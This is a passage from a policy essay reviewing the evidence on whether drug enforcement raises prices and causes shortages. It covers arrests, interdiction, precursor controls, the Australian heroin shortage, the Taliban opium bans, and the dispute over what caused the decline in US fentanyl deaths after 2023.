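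The arrests may not have caused the price increase. A surge in demand for cocaine in one state could raise both its price and the number of arrests. Police might also make more arrests when drugs become cheaper, which would bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Kuziemko and Levitt couldn't tell which bias was larger.

The price data were poor as well. DEA agents don't buy a random sample of the drugs on sale, and some records contained obvious errors. Kuziemko and Levitt got nonsensical results unless they dropped the highest and lowest prices in each year. When they let each state have its own long-term trend, the estimates became too imprecise to interpret.

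Other studies haven't confirmed their finding about arrests. *The impact of arrest and seizure on drug crime and harms* (Eggins, Hine and colleagues, 2020) describes a study by Freeborn of 191 American counties in 37 states, which found no significant relationship between the arrest rate for cocaine dealers and the price of a pure gram. It also describes a comparison of two Swiss cities. Police in Bern increased arrests of heroin dealers and seizures of their stock, while police in Zurich did not change their approach. The price of heroin fell in Bern to a level not significantly different from the price in Zurich. Heroin use declined in both cities but remained higher in Bern. Those results come from interviews with visible heroin users, so they may not apply to people who bought the drug discreetly.

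Eggins and colleagues set out to review all the rigorous evidence on arresting drug suppliers or seizing their goods. They searched a database of policing research for work published between 2004 and 2018, checked the reference lists of earlier reviews, and found only 13 studies that met their standards. Three of these covered prices. Few of the 13 gave enough information to calculate the size of an effect, and those that did measured different outcomes, so Eggins and colleagues couldn't combine them into an overall estimate.

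Caulkins and Reuter conclude that a ban with modest enforcement, roughly that of the United States in 1980, achieves most of the possible increase in price. They argue that the country could cut its drug prisoners from 500,000 to 250,000 without greatly increasing drug use. The evidence is consistent with their view, but it doesn't rule out the moderate effect that Kuziemko and Levitt found.

### Do seizures predict prices?

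Miron mentions two early American studies that looked for a link between seizures and prices. DiNardo (1993) combined state cocaine prices with survey data on cocaine use and found no evidence that seizures made the drug more expensive or reduced its use. Yuan and Caulkins (1998) found that cocaine and heroin prices were generally lower when officers made more seizures.

A larger flow of drugs lowers the price and also gives officers more to seize. Prices could therefore fall as seizures rise, even if the seizures themselves push prices up.

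Studies elsewhere have found the opposite. Eggins and colleagues describe a comparison by Keefer, Loayza and Soares (2008) in which countries that seized more cocaine and heroin per resident also had higher prices. But countries differ in other ways that affect drug prices. For example, a rich, remote country might have both expensive drugs and a well-funded customs service without one causing the other.

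Research in Canberra by Smithson and colleagues is more informative because it follows one city over time. Federal police seizures explained between 10 and 20 per cent of the variation in street heroin purity over the following year. Months with more seizures also had fewer ambulance call-outs for overdoses and more people starting methadone treatment. But the data included a severe heroin shortage in 2001, so the results may depend on that unusual event.

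### The dispute over interdiction

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, several American studies concluded that interdiction was a poor way to reduce cocaine use, because even large increases in seizure rates would have little effect in the countries where people use the drug. Aziani (2026) says these findings helped shift drug-control money away from interdiction. In 1994, Rydell and Everingham of the RAND Corporation concluded that domestic enforcement and treatment were better value. Most such studies used the additive model of pricing, which gives low estimates of interdiction's effect.

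Crane, Rivolo and Comfort of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the Pentagon, challenged this view in 1997. They argued that major interdiction operations had caused sudden rises in American cocaine prices, especially in 1989–90 and 1995. Hospital data suggest that overdoses fell both times.

At the peak of the first shortage, cocaine cost 50 to 100 per cent more than before, and prices stayed high for about 18 months. The annual average rose only 24 per cent, from $190 to $235 a pure gram, because it smooths out the peak. But Caulkins and Reuter attribute the shortage to both American operations and the Colombian government's war with traffickers based in Medellín, so it doesn't show what American interdiction would have achieved by itself.

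The 1995 episode followed a Peruvian campaign, with American help, to intercept the planes that traffickers had relied on heavily to carry coca paste to Colombia. Caulkins and Reuter describe a "possible" shortage that was shorter than the first, and say that traffickers have since found ways around the tactic.

In 1999, a National Research Council committee concluded that the Institute for Defense Analyses study was too flawed to use as a basis for policy. One flaw was the assumption that cocaine prices would have followed a smooth downward curve without interdiction, which let Crane and his colleagues attribute a rise above that curve to whichever operation had happened around the same time. They had no good way to rule out other causes, such as a change in demand or fighting between traffickers and the Colombian government. They also relied on data from the DEA's undercover purchases,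 the same unrepresentative data that Kuziemko and Levitt used later.

Caulkins and Reuter accept that interdiction probably contributed to the 1989–90 shortage, but they don't think a government can plan on causing another by spending more. A police department can hire another officer and expect a fairly predictable number of extra arrests, whereas most major drug shortages have involved a good deal of luck. Nobody has produced a serious estimate of what it costs to cause a shortage.

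Australia may have had the most successful interdiction operation against heroin. In October 2000, investigators broke up a Fijian front company belonging to a group that smuggled heroin into Australia and Canada, and seized 357 kilograms. The price of a pure gram rose from 750 to 2,250 dollars between 2000 and 2001 and was still 1,500 dollars in 2003. Overdoses fell by as much as 80 per cent within three months. Some observers, including the UN drugs office, believe the operation persuaded Asian traffickers to look for easier markets.

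Other researchers dispute that explanation. Caulkins and Reuter consider interdiction the most plausible cause because the October operation exposed the group's method of hiding heroin in legitimate cargo and removed several important smugglers. They don't credit the weight of heroin seized, since officers in Bangkok had taken 126 kilograms from the same group in January 2000 without putting it out of business. Australia may also be easier to protect than the United States because it has no land border for smugglers to cross.

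### Cocaine today and the boat strikes

The UN and European figures given earlier suggest that cocaine has become much more plentiful since most of this research was done. In the United States, a gram of pure cocaine now costs a little over half the price published in 2009, according to recent press reports. The two prices come from different sources, so the comparison is rough, but adjusting for inflation would make the fall larger.

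In September 2025, the American military began attacking boats it suspected of carrying drugs, killing people on board. There is no sound estimate of how the strikes have affected the flow of cocaine or its price.

The boat strikes began suddenly enough to allow a good study of their effect on prices, but researchers no longer have the detailed American price records they would need. Occasional press reports aren't precise enough to detect a change of 10 or 20 per cent. Counts of destroyed boats are even less useful than ordinary seizure totals, because nobody can weigh or test cocaine that has sunk.

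The extra pay crews demand for taking more risk might be small compared with the value of the cocaine. Suppose a boat carries a tonne of cocaine and each of its four crew members now demands another $100,000. That adds $400 to the cost of a kilogram. If a kilogram costs $15,000 on import and $100,000 at retail, this would have a small effect on the retail price. It would rise by about 0.4 per cent if dealers passed on only the extra $400, and by about 2.7 per cent if they raised their prices in proportion to the import price.

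The effect would be larger if traffickers couldn't hire crews at a price they were willing to pay and had no other way to move the cocaine. Peru's 1995 campaign may have come close to this by making a major smuggling method too dangerous, but any shortage it caused in the United States was brief.

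## Can controls on ingredients and crops cause shortages?

Controls on drug crops and ingredients have caused some of the sharpest shortages on record, but many have failed. The successes are surprising because these materials make up so little of a drug's retail price.

Suppose the chemicals for a kilogram of cocaine cost $20, and a new rule makes them ten times as expensive. That adds $180 to the cost of a kilogram that exporters sell for $2,000 and Americans buy for $100,000. The retail price would rise by about 0.2 per cent if dealers passed on only the extra $180, and by 9 per cent if everyone raised prices in proportion. A control can have a much larger effect only if producers can't get enough of the material at any price.

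### The 1995 methamphetamine shortage

Controls on ingredients seem to have caused a methamphetamine shortage in the United States in mid-1995, when the federal government shut down companies that were diverting precursors to methamphetamine makers. A few firms dominated the distribution of these chemicals, so the closures removed much of the supply at once. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, tracked the aftermath, mainly through Californian records.

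| Measure | Change | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | About 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Fell 50% | About 18 months |
| Treatment admissions | Fell 35% | About 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | About 18 months |

The share of arrestees who tested positive for methamphetamine also fell by 55 per cent. Hospital admissions and arrests for cocaine and heroin didn't change, so a general shift in policing or record-keeping is unlikely to explain the results. The agreement between so many indicators makes this one of the most convincing cases of enforcement causing a shortage.

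The price of methamphetamine returned to normal within four months, while the drug was still heavily diluted and hospitals were still seeing fewer users, so the price alone understated how long the shortage lasted. Dobkin and Nicosia found no substantial fall in property or violent crime, even though methamphetamine use and crime usually go together. They inferred from the market's recovery that producers had eventually found other ingredients.

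### How often precursor controls work

Most precursor controls have had less effect. *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) reviewed 26 studies published between 2003 and 2023. Twenty used data from the United States, three from Australia, and one each from Canada, Mexico and the Czech Republic. Methamphetamine featured in 23 studies, cocaine in three and heroin in one. The studies covered 37 interventions, and the reviewers judged 14 of them effective.

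| Type of intervention | Number studied | Number effective |
|---|---|---|
| Closing companies that diverted chemicals | 2 | 2 |
| Wholesale controls | 10 | 5 |
| Retail controls | 25 | 7 |

Seven successes out of 25 overstates how well retail controls work. These controls mostly limit pharmacy sales of medicines containing a methamphetamine precursor, and several counted as effective because police found fewer small laboratories, which doesn't mean that the drug became harder to buy. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) compared American states that introduced such rules at different times. The rules cut the number of laboratories in a state by 36 per cent but didn't change methamphetamine prices, consumption or arrests. Large producers didn't get their ingredients from local pharmacies.

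Freylejer and Orr, whose 2023 study is part of the review, did find an effect on price. They estimated that the state rules raised the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States by 114 to 190 per cent. Imports from Mexico then took a larger share of the market, which limited the price rise to 30 to 35 per cent near the border and 40 to 55 per cent in the places farthest from it. These increases are still large and hard to reconcile with the finding of no change, so the effect of retail rules on price remains uncertain.

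Mexico's experience also suggests that a control's effect depends on whom it targets. After the government closed a rogue pharmaceutical company in 2007, methamphetamine treatment admissions fell by 56 per cent in Mexico and by 48 per cent in Texas. A rule later that year requiring prescriptions for medicines containing the precursor had no detectable effect in either place.

Some controls may have strengthened more capable suppliers. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* (Petruželka and Barták, 2020) found no change in the overall number of methamphetamine arrests after the Czech Republic restricted precursors in 2009, but organised crime groups became more involved. These groups could buy ingredients in neighbouring countries with weaker rules. Canada tightened its controls in stages in 2003 and 2004, and methamphetamine in the United States became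 purer after the first two stages, possibly because Mexican producers had replaced Canadian ones.

Among the controls that worked, methamphetamine shortages usually lasted between four months and two years. Heroin shortages lasted longer. A 1989 American law restricted the main chemical that heroin makers need, and over the following two to five years heroin's price was 93 per cent higher and its purity 40 per cent lower. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that heroin and cocaine makers have fewer substitute chemicals than methamphetamine makers and can't move production as easily. A 2005 rule on mixtures containing the same chemical had no effect, probably because heroin makers weren't using the mixtures.

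None of the 26 studies was a randomised trial, and 24 were interrupted time series, which compare an outcome's trend before and after a known date. This method works well if nothing else happened around that date. Giommoni and colleagues thought most of the studies had a low risk of bias, but in seven they saw a high risk that some other event had affected the results. None of the studies looked closely at how strictly officials enforced the rules, and none covered fentanyl precursors.

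The 14 successes may not all be separate events either. James Cunningham and his co-workers, who produced nearly half of the studies, credited a 1995 federal law with reducing methamphetamine hospital admissions in California by 48 per cent and arrests by 51 per cent. Dobkin and Nicosia credited the company closures of the same year with reducing both by 50 per cent. These are almost certainly the same decline, so the review probably counts one shortage twice.

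### The evidence on cocaine chemicals

Cunningham's group also studied what happened after December 2006, when the United States restricted a close substitute for the main cocaine-processing chemical because American production and exports of the substitute had surged. They reported that the price of cocaine then doubled, its purity fell by 35 per cent, and the share of Americans who had used cocaine in the past year fell by 32 per cent. These changes showed little or no sign of reversing during the five to eight years that researchers followed them.

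If the rule caused all this, it was one of the most successful drug-control measures ever and cost very little. It would also mean that an American regulation kept South American processors short of a chemical for years without suppliers elsewhere making up the shortfall. Caulkins called the finding "unprecedented and wholly unanticipated".

Another possible cause is that Mexico's new president, Felipe Calderón, sent troops against the country's drug traffickers that same month. The traffickers moved much of the cocaine that Americans used. Cunningham and his colleagues found no similar change in heroin or marijuana, which also crossed the Mexican border. This is evidence against a general disruption of smuggling, but it doesn't rule out one that mainly affected cocaine.

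The evidence for earlier cocaine controls has a similar weakness. The price of cocaine rose by 36 per cent after the United States restricted the main processing chemical in October 1989, and the increase lasted one to two years. But Colombia was at war with the Medellín traffickers at the time, which may also have raised the price. Controls on other cocaine chemicals in 1992 and 1995 each affected only one of the three indicators that Cunningham's group examined.

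Giommoni and colleagues propose looking for the 2006 rule's effect outside the United States. Every country gets its cocaine from South America, so if the rule left processors short of a chemical, cocaine should have become scarcer in Europe and Australia too. All three cocaine studies in the review used American data, so they don't show whether it did.

### Australia's heroin shortage

Heroin became scarce across Australia in January 2001. Its price jumped and overdoses fell, as the earlier discussion of interdiction described. There is also unusually good evidence on how hard buyers found it to get heroin. *Evaluating explanations of the Australian 'heroin shortage'* (Degenhardt, Reuter and colleagues, 2005) cites surveys of people who injected drugs. The median respondent said that getting heroin took 80 minutes longer in January and February 2001 than in December 2000. In April, 71 per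 cent still found it harder to get than in December.

Opioid deaths among Australians aged 15 to 54 fell from 1,116 in 1999 to 386 in 2001 and stayed at about that level for the next three years, according to *The "lessons" of the Australian "heroin shortage"* (Degenhardt, Day and colleagues, 2006). A fall in demand can't explain this, because users still named heroin as their preferred drug and its price went up.

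The cause of Australia's heroin shortage is harder to establish. *The Causes, Course and Consequences of the Heroin Shortage in Australia* (Nicholas, 2004) summarises the main inquiry for police. Researchers interviewed 82 heroin users and 172 health and law enforcement officials. As part of the inquiry, Degenhardt and colleagues listed every proposed explanation and assessed which ones fitted the evidence.

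Enforcement may have caused Australia's heroin shortage because so few people supplied the market. Police sources said that six major suppliers ran most of the trade in the late 1990s, three of them on a large scale. Australia gave its federal police and customs service more money in 1998, and they began working more closely with police in Asia. Officers seized 509 kilograms of heroin at the border in 1999 and 269 kilograms in 2000, compared with an average of 54 kilograms a year from 1996 to 1998. The three smaller suppliers reportedly stopped after the first large seizures, and the three largest pulled back from Australia after further seizures and arrests.

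Many people blamed Australia's heroin shortage on a poor opium harvest in Myanmar, where almost all of the country's supply came from. Drought and government eradication had reduced opium production there between 1996 and 1999. But Vancouver and Hong Kong bought heroin from the same region and had no shortage at the time. The same objection applies to the theory that producers had switched from heroin to methamphetamine. Laboratories also made heroin for only about a month after each harvest, so they had plenty of time to make both drugs.

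Another theory was that traffickers had moved to the growing Chinese market. That would have been an odd choice, because they could buy 700 grams of heroin in Hong Kong for about 20,000 Australian dollars and sell it in New South Wales for 100,000. If they did move, a greater risk of arrest in Australia could explain why they gave up that profit.

Importers probably did not create the shortage deliberately to raise prices, although some police officers suspected they had. Rival traffickers would have had to give up most of their income at once and trust one another not to cheat. Local policing is an even less likely cause, because the main crackdown in Cabramatta, the centre of Sydney's heroin trade, began in July 2001, six months after the shortage started.

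Dietze and Fitzgerald argued that the glut of the late 1990s was the anomaly, and that supply might have just returned to normal in 2001. Degenhardt and colleagues replied with a principal component analysis of 17 indicators from New South Wales. A contrast between the months before and after January 2001 explained 47 per cent of the variation over time, while a contrast between the peak of the glut and other months explained 8 per cent. The two patterns were uncorrelated, and they took this as a sign that the glut and the shortage were independent events. But principal component analysis always produces uncorrelated patterns, so it can't show this. The analysis does show that the change in 2001 was large and abrupt, which a gradual return to normal wouldn't explain.

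Degenhardt and colleagues concluded that several causes probably worked together. The glut cut importers' profits just as enforcement raised their risks, and smaller harvests in Southeast Asia made lost heroin harder to replace. This explanation is plausible, but much of the evidence for it comes from police and customs officers, who had a reason to credit their own work.

The share of the heroin market that officers seized is also uncertain. According to the 2005 article, a tonne of heroin was about a sixth of what Australians used in a year, but according to the 2006 article, the roughly one tonne seized in 2000 was 30 per cent. If the second figure is right, officers were seizing a far larger share than police normally do, and this case is weak evidence about routine seizures.

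### Spraying coca in Colombia

Colombia tried to reduce its coca crop by spraying herbicide from aircraft. The government sprayed where farmers were growing the most coca, so simply comparing sprayed and unsprayed areas would be misleading. In 2006, after Ecuador complained that the herbicide was doing damage on its side of the border, Colombia promised not to spray within 10 kilometres of it. In *On the Effects of Enforcement on Illegal Markets* (2017), the economists Daniel Mejía, Pascual Restrepo and Sandra Rozo compared land just inside this strip with land just outside it.

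Mejía and his colleagues estimated that spraying another 100 hectares reduced coca cultivation by only 2 to 3 hectares, and concluded that spraying was not a cost-effective way to reduce cocaine production. Even that estimate may be too high, because some farmers may have moved their coca into the protected strip. This would widen the difference between the two sides without reducing the total crop.

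### The Taliban's opium bans

The Taliban have twice cut a drug crop by more than any spraying programme has. Their July 2000 ban reduced Afghan opium production by 94 per cent and world production in 2001 by about two-thirds. Yet Degenhardt and colleagues note that the countries Afghanistan supplied had no shortage comparable to Australia's at the time, and stored opium was clearly part of the reason.

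The Taliban announced another ban in April 2022, eight months after returning to power. UNODC's *Afghanistan Opium Survey 2025* (2025) puts the area under poppy at 232,000 hectares in 2022, 12,800 in 2024 and 10,200 in 2025. It attributes the low output of 2025 to both drought and the ban. Bjelica's *Afghan Opium Poppy Cultivation on the Rise* (2026), citing UNODC's latest survey, reports that cultivation rose fourfold in 2026.

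| Year | Poppy area (hectares) | Opium output (tonnes) | Opium price per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 232,000 | 6,200 | Below $100 before the ban |
| 2025 | 10,200 | 296 | $570 |
| 2026 | Over 43,000 | Just under 1,500 | $500 |

Prices reported in Khaama Press' *Afghanistan Opium Production Rises Fivefold in 2026, UNODC* (2026) show that opium became scarce in Afghanistan. Heroin users abroad were slower to feel the shortage. In mid-2026, UNODC estimated that Afghan stocks could last until the end of the year if people kept using Afghan opiates at the pre-ban rate, according to KabulNow (2026). Khaama Press reports only early signs of declining heroin supplies in Europe, even after three very small harvests.

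Given Miron's markup for heroin, even a fivefold rise in the opium price would add only about half of 1 per cent to the street price if dealers passed on only the dollar increase. A crop ban has a large effect on users only if stocks run out and nobody else has grown enough to make up the shortfall. Reuters (2025) reported that the opium price fell in 2025 despite the smaller harvest, so Afghan buyers don't seem to have been competing harder for what was left.

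Growers elsewhere have replaced some of the Afghan crop, though probably not most of it. Myanmar became the largest producer, with 53,000 hectares in 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *'Without Opium, We Cannot Afford Food'* (2026). Even if all of that land had been newly planted, it would have replaced less than a quarter of the land that Afghan farmers took out of poppy. Bjelica describes signs that Afghan farmers are expanding cultivation in parts of Pakistan and Iran, and her team interviewed two men who had gone there to grow poppy. Nobody seems to have a reliable estimate of how much land this involves.

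The 2026 figures are uncertain too. The Taliban say the true poppy area is about half of UNODC's estimate, according to Newsbeast's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report on the survey. They also say they destroyed 22,000 hectares of poppy that year, a claim UNODC could not verify, according to VOA's *UN reports sharp increase in opium poppy cultivation and production in Afghanistan* (2026). But even half of UNODC's estimate would be about twice the 2025 area.

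### Why these shortages began and ended

Enforcement worked best where a drug market depended on only a few suppliers. Closing two companies disrupted methamphetamine markets more than most rules covering thousands of pharmacies did, and Australia's heroin came through six main suppliers. Afghanistan is the exception, because enforcement worked there even though a vast number of farmers grew poppies. Taliban forces across the country could find a field and threaten its owner, which is much harder to do from an aircraft.

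Surprise probably helped in 1995, because methamphetamine makers had little chance to stockpile before the closures. But farmers and traders knew about the 2022 opium ban before most of them had to comply. They brought in a full harvest that year, and anyone who held on to opium could later sell it for several times as much. This may be the main reason a much larger cut in production took so much longer to affect drug users. Surprise can't have been essential in Australia, where two years of large seizures had given traffickers plenty of warning.

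The length of each shortage depended on how quickly someone could replace the missing supply. American methamphetamine makers needed about 18 months to find new sources. In Australia, couriers and inexperienced groups began bringing in smaller loads, but they couldn't match the volumes that the large importers had hidden in sea cargo. Price and purity hadn't returned to their earlier levels by late 2003.

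The Taliban's first ban collapsed after a year because the United States invaded and toppled the Taliban government, so it doesn't show how long the Taliban could have kept farmers from planting. The second ban was a better test. In late 2025, UNODC cited the near-disappearance of poppy from its traditional strongholds as evidence of the ban's "scale and durability", as quoted in the BBC's *Afghan opium crop plummets after Taliban ban* (2025). Within a year the crop had quadrupled, mostly because of planting in the northeast, far from the traditional strongholds in the southwest.

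The ban had made poppy much more tempting to grow. In 2023, a hectare of wheat earned a little over $770 and a hectare of poppy about $10,000, according to NDTV Profit. Farmers told Bjelica's team about debts, water shortages and poor returns from legal crops. Some hid poppy among cereals or behind compound walls, and others staggered their planting so that officials would be less likely to find it all. Opium sales brought in about $525 million in 2026, more than in any year since 2018 except 2022, even though the harvest was about a quarter of its pre-ban size.

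UNODC estimated in 2025 that Afghan farmers needed about $500 million of support to make a living from other crops, and only a tenth of that money had arrived. Without the rest, the Taliban have to rely on force. Two people died in May 2026 when security forces went to destroy poppy fields in Badakhshan, the northeastern province that now grows the most.

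## Did a supply shock reduce American fentanyl deaths after 2023?

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid much stronger than heroin. Mexican traffickers make most of what Americans use, largely with precursor chemicals from China. American deaths from fentanyl began falling in 2023, and some researchers think a shortage of these chemicals was the cause. If they're right, the shortage probably saved more lives than any other described so far.

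Midgette and Reuter put the 12-month total of overdose deaths at about 110,000 in June 2023 and 72,000 in August 2025. Deaths involving fentanyl fell by about half over that period. Other overdose deaths have stayed at roughly 21,000 to 22,000 a year since 2018. White House figures in La Razón's *Donald Trump reivindica ofensiva contra los cárteles* (2026) imply more deaths without synthetic opioids, but that number also barely changed, from about 32,400 in 2024 to 31,900 in 2025. So any explanation has to account for a large, fast fall mostly confined to fentanyl deaths.

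### Evidence of a shortage

Vangelov, Reuter and colleagues (2026) argued in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* that a major disruption of the fentanyl trade had sharply reduced deaths in the United States and Canada from mid- or late 2023. They also suggested, less firmly, that Chinese government action might have caused the disruption. The disruption could have reduced deaths even if Chinese action did not cause it.

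In the DEA data they used, average powder purity fell from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to 11 per cent by the end of 2024. Fentanyl seizures also fell, by 37 per cent, according to Inter-American Dialogue's *The Surprising Factors Behind the Decline in the Fentanyl Epidemic*. As with other drugs, though, seizure totals are a poor guide to supply.

Reddit posts gave more direct evidence about availability. Complaints about fentanyl shortages increased in July 2023, spiked later that year and remained common in 2024. However, the posts don't represent everyone who uses fentanyl, and talk of a shortage can spread online to people who haven't experienced one.

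But researchers were hearing similar reports elsewhere. In OPB's *The pipeline of deadly fentanyl into the U.S. may be drying up* (2024), Vanda Felbab-Brown of the Brookings Institution described surprisingly heavy dilution and claims of shortages in some places. Nabarun Dasgupta, an epidemiologist whose laboratory tests street drugs, had received samples that contained the industrial chemical BTMPS but no fentanyl. Both later criticised parts of the supply-shock argument, so their observations from 2024 are especially useful.

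Fentanyl deaths in Canada began falling at about the same time as in the United States, even though Canada has a different approach to treatment and harm reduction (reducing the dangers of drug use without requiring people to stop). Canadian criminals make most of the country's fentanyl, so American operations on the Mexican border shouldn't affect the Canadian supply. Both countries' suppliers used Chinese precursors, so a shortage of these chemicals is a plausible common cause. However, both countries were also recovering from the pandemic, which is another possible cause.

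### Did China cause it?

The main objection to the Chinese explanation is that American deaths started to fall several months before Presidents Biden and Xi announced a joint effort against precursor suppliers in November 2023. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests* (2026), Chinese authorities then arrested about 300 people and moved to restrict roughly 55 more substances. The Chinese embassy says the government shut down 286 companies between October 2023 and August 2025.

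Keith Humphreys, one of Vangelov's co-authors, suggests that China may have started its crackdown months before the announcement. Felbab-Brown doubts this, because China's relations with the United States were tense at the time and the Chinese government would have wanted credit for helping. Nobody has produced evidence of an earlier crackdown large enough to cause a shortage.

Midgette and Reuter cite the DEA's 2025 threat assessment as evidence for a supply shock. The agency said that fentanyl purity had declined throughout 2024 and that many Mexican producers seemed to be having trouble getting some key precursors. It also reported that some Chinese suppliers had become wary of selling to foreign customers. These findings support the idea that Chinese controls made fentanyl harder to produce in 2024, but they don't explain why deaths began falling in mid-2023.

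Enforcement in China also seems to have been uneven. An employee of a chemical manufacturer in Hubei told reporters that some companies had left the business since 2023. The employee's own company still sold controlled chemicals, including to customers in Mexico, and said doing so was "not much trouble".

It is also unclear why traffickers haven't replaced Chinese precursors, a failure that Jonathan Caulkins, another co-author of the supply-shock paper, calls a puzzle. Cato, a libertarian think tank, notes that precursors also come from India and Southeast Asia. Past methamphetamine precursor controls usually caused shortages of two years or less, but American overdose deaths have been falling for more than three years. Caulkins thinks later enforcement in the United States, Mexico and Canada may have prolonged the disruption. The war between factions of the Sinaloa cartel may have too, although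 it started in September 2024, after the decline had begun.

### The dispute over purity

Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026) challenged the purity evidence in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, a peer-reviewed article in *Science Advances*. They compared the DEA's national purity figures with fentanyl deaths in each of the four Census Bureau regions. If purity was driving deaths, deaths should have risen and fallen with it.

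The DEA's figure doubled from 12.8 per cent in July 2022 to 25.8 per cent in September 2023. It then dropped from 24.7 per cent in October 2023 to 11.2 per cent in September 2024.

| Region | Change in monthly death rate while purity doubled | Change while purity halved |
|---|---|---|
| Northeast | −20.3% | −48.8% |
| Midwest | −45.4% | −47.5% |
| South | −15.1% | −46.5% |
| West | +9.0% | −44.2% |

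Only the West had more deaths at the end of the first period than at the start. The percentages compare single months, so they may exaggerate the early decline. Midgette and Reuter describe national deaths as roughly level until June 2023.

Dasgupta and colleagues also criticised a correlation of 0.37 that Vangelov's team had reported between purity and deaths. Two series that each rise and then fall over a few years can be correlated even if neither affects the other. To show this, Dasgupta and colleagues compared overdose deaths with two measures that shouldn't directly affect them, and found correlations of 0.63 with inflation and −0.73 with consumer confidence. Both are stronger than the correlation with purity, so the original figure is very weak evidence that purity affected deaths.

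They then removed the trend in each series and the part of each month's change that earlier changes predicted, to test whether unexpected changes in purity coincided with unexpected changes in deaths. They found a statistically significant relationship only while purity was falling, and then only in the Northeast and Midwest, not in the South or West.

For the whole country over both periods, each additional percentage point of purity was associated with 0.026 more deaths per 100,000 people a month. At that rate, the 13.5-point fall in purity would have reduced the monthly death rate by about 0.35 per 100,000. The actual reductions ranged from 0.72 in the South and West to 1.02 in the Northeast. If the relationship was causal at all, the fall in purity would account for between a third and a half of the decline.

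These tests had only 12 to 15 months of data for each region and period, so they could easily have missed a real effect. In the Northeast, for example, the estimated effect while purity was rising was close to zero, but the margin of error included an effect as large as the West's. The negative controls don't rule out an effect of purity either. After filtering, the relationships with inflation and consumer confidence reversed direction. Purity's relationship with deaths was positive in every region before and after filtering when purity was falling, but when purity was rising, filtering changed the relationship from negative to roughly zero everywhere except the West.

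A change in which samples the DEA tested causes problems for both sides. According to *Data and code from: Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* (2026), the notes accompanying the article, one DEA testing programme began focusing on seizures of more than 800 grams in January 2023. In July, the agency told its other laboratories to prioritise samples of at least that size. Large wholesale seizures tend to be purer than street drugs. In 2023, average purity was 33.5 per cent in that programme and 19.7 per cent in the DEA's regional laboratories.

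The 2023 peak in purity may therefore be partly a result of testing purer samples. If so, some of the later fall wasn't real, which weakens the evidence for a supply shock. But the earlier doubling in purity may not have been real either, which would make it less surprising that deaths didn't rise. Recorded purity was almost as low in July 2022, when deaths were near their peak, as it was in September 2024.

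Evidence from Canada is also mixed. A study of British Columbia by Tobias and colleagues, which the re-analysis cites, used drug samples from 16 health districts. On average, a one-point increase in fentanyl concentration was associated with 0.072 more drug deaths per 100,000 people, but the relationship varied greatly between districts. In Toronto, deaths peaked in late 2020 or early 2021, while purity stayed high until early 2024. Falling purity therefore can't have started the decline in Toronto's deaths, though it may have contributed later.

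The re-analysis shows that the DEA's national purity figures can't establish why deaths fell. It didn't test the Reddit posts or the seizure figures, and Dasgupta and colleagues accept that changes in local purity may affect local deaths.

The timing of the decline is a stronger objection to a single national cause that started in 2023. *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026) reports that overdose death rates peaked before mid-2023 in 45 states. In every region, however, deaths fell fastest in 2024. A supply shock could explain why the decline became so fast, even if something else had already started it in most of the country.

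### Weaker drugs, smaller supply and fewer deaths

Street fentanyl can get weaker without getting harder to find. Suppose a dealer sells 1,000 bags a week, each with 100 milligrams of powder that is 20 per cent fentanyl, for a total of 20 grams of fentanyl. If his supplier can send only half as much, he might dilute the powder to 10 per cent and keep selling 1,000 bags. His customers can still find a bag easily, but they need two bags to get the fentanyl that used to be in one.

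But he might instead receive the usual 20 grams, dilute it to 10 per cent and sell 2,000 bags. Purity would fall by just as much without any reduction in supply. Deaths could also fall with no change in purity or supply if customers took smaller doses or stopped using alone. A fall in purity therefore doesn't prove that supply shrank, and a fall in deaths doesn't prove that either purity or supply fell.

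Prices could help distinguish these cases, but the price data are poor. Inter-American Dialogue reports that the street price hasn't risen. If the price of a gram of powder stayed the same while purity fell from 19.5 to 10.3 per cent, the price of pure fentanyl rose by 89 per cent, which would suggest that supply fell. But if the purity figures are misleading, the price of pure fentanyl may not have risen much, and a fall in demand could explain the smaller market.

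Urine tests avoid the problem of how police choose samples. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* (Giangrande and Swartz, 2026) studied 339 people entering a Chicago methadone clinic. Among those who tested positive for fentanyl, concentrations were 54 per cent lower in 2024 than in 2023, and 72 per cent lower in 2025. Morphine concentrations didn't change, so a general reduction in opioid use is unlikely to explain the difference. The study covers only one clinic, and its patients were 57 years old on average, but it is good evidence that these users were absorbing less fentanyl.

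Dahlen, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Proportion of Fentanyl Reports in Illicit Drug Seizures and Opioid Mortality*, found that fentanyl's share of reports from drug seizures fell from 28.8 to 23.2 per cent as opioid deaths halved. They estimated that this fall was associated with only 9.2 per cent of the decline in deaths. However, their data did not measure purity, so a bag counted as fentanyl whether it was 5 or 25 per cent pure. Their method also relied on differences between states, so it would not detect a nationwide fall in purity.

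Pills kept weakening in 2025 while powder changed little, according to the latest DEA figures, reported in Filter's *Fentanyl Pill Purity Has Dropped by Nearly Half Since 2024*. Deaths in the table are those involving synthetic opioids. The 2023 death figure comes from Driscoll (2026), *Study: Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Led to Drop in Opioid Overdose Deaths*, and the later ones come from the White House.

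| Year | Average powder purity | Pills with at least 2 mg of fentanyl | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 19.5% | 76% | About 73,000 |
| 2024 | 11.4% | About 50% | 48,913 |
| 2025 | 10.3% | 29% | 38,084 |

Deaths fell by 22 per cent in 2025 even though powder purity dropped by only about one percentage point. Most illicit fentanyl is still powder, so weaker pills probably don't explain all of that year's fall in deaths.

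### Other explanations

Midgette and Reuter considered several alternative explanations and found none that could account for the whole decline in deaths. Reuter also co-wrote the supply-shock paper, so their essay isn't an independent judgement on it.

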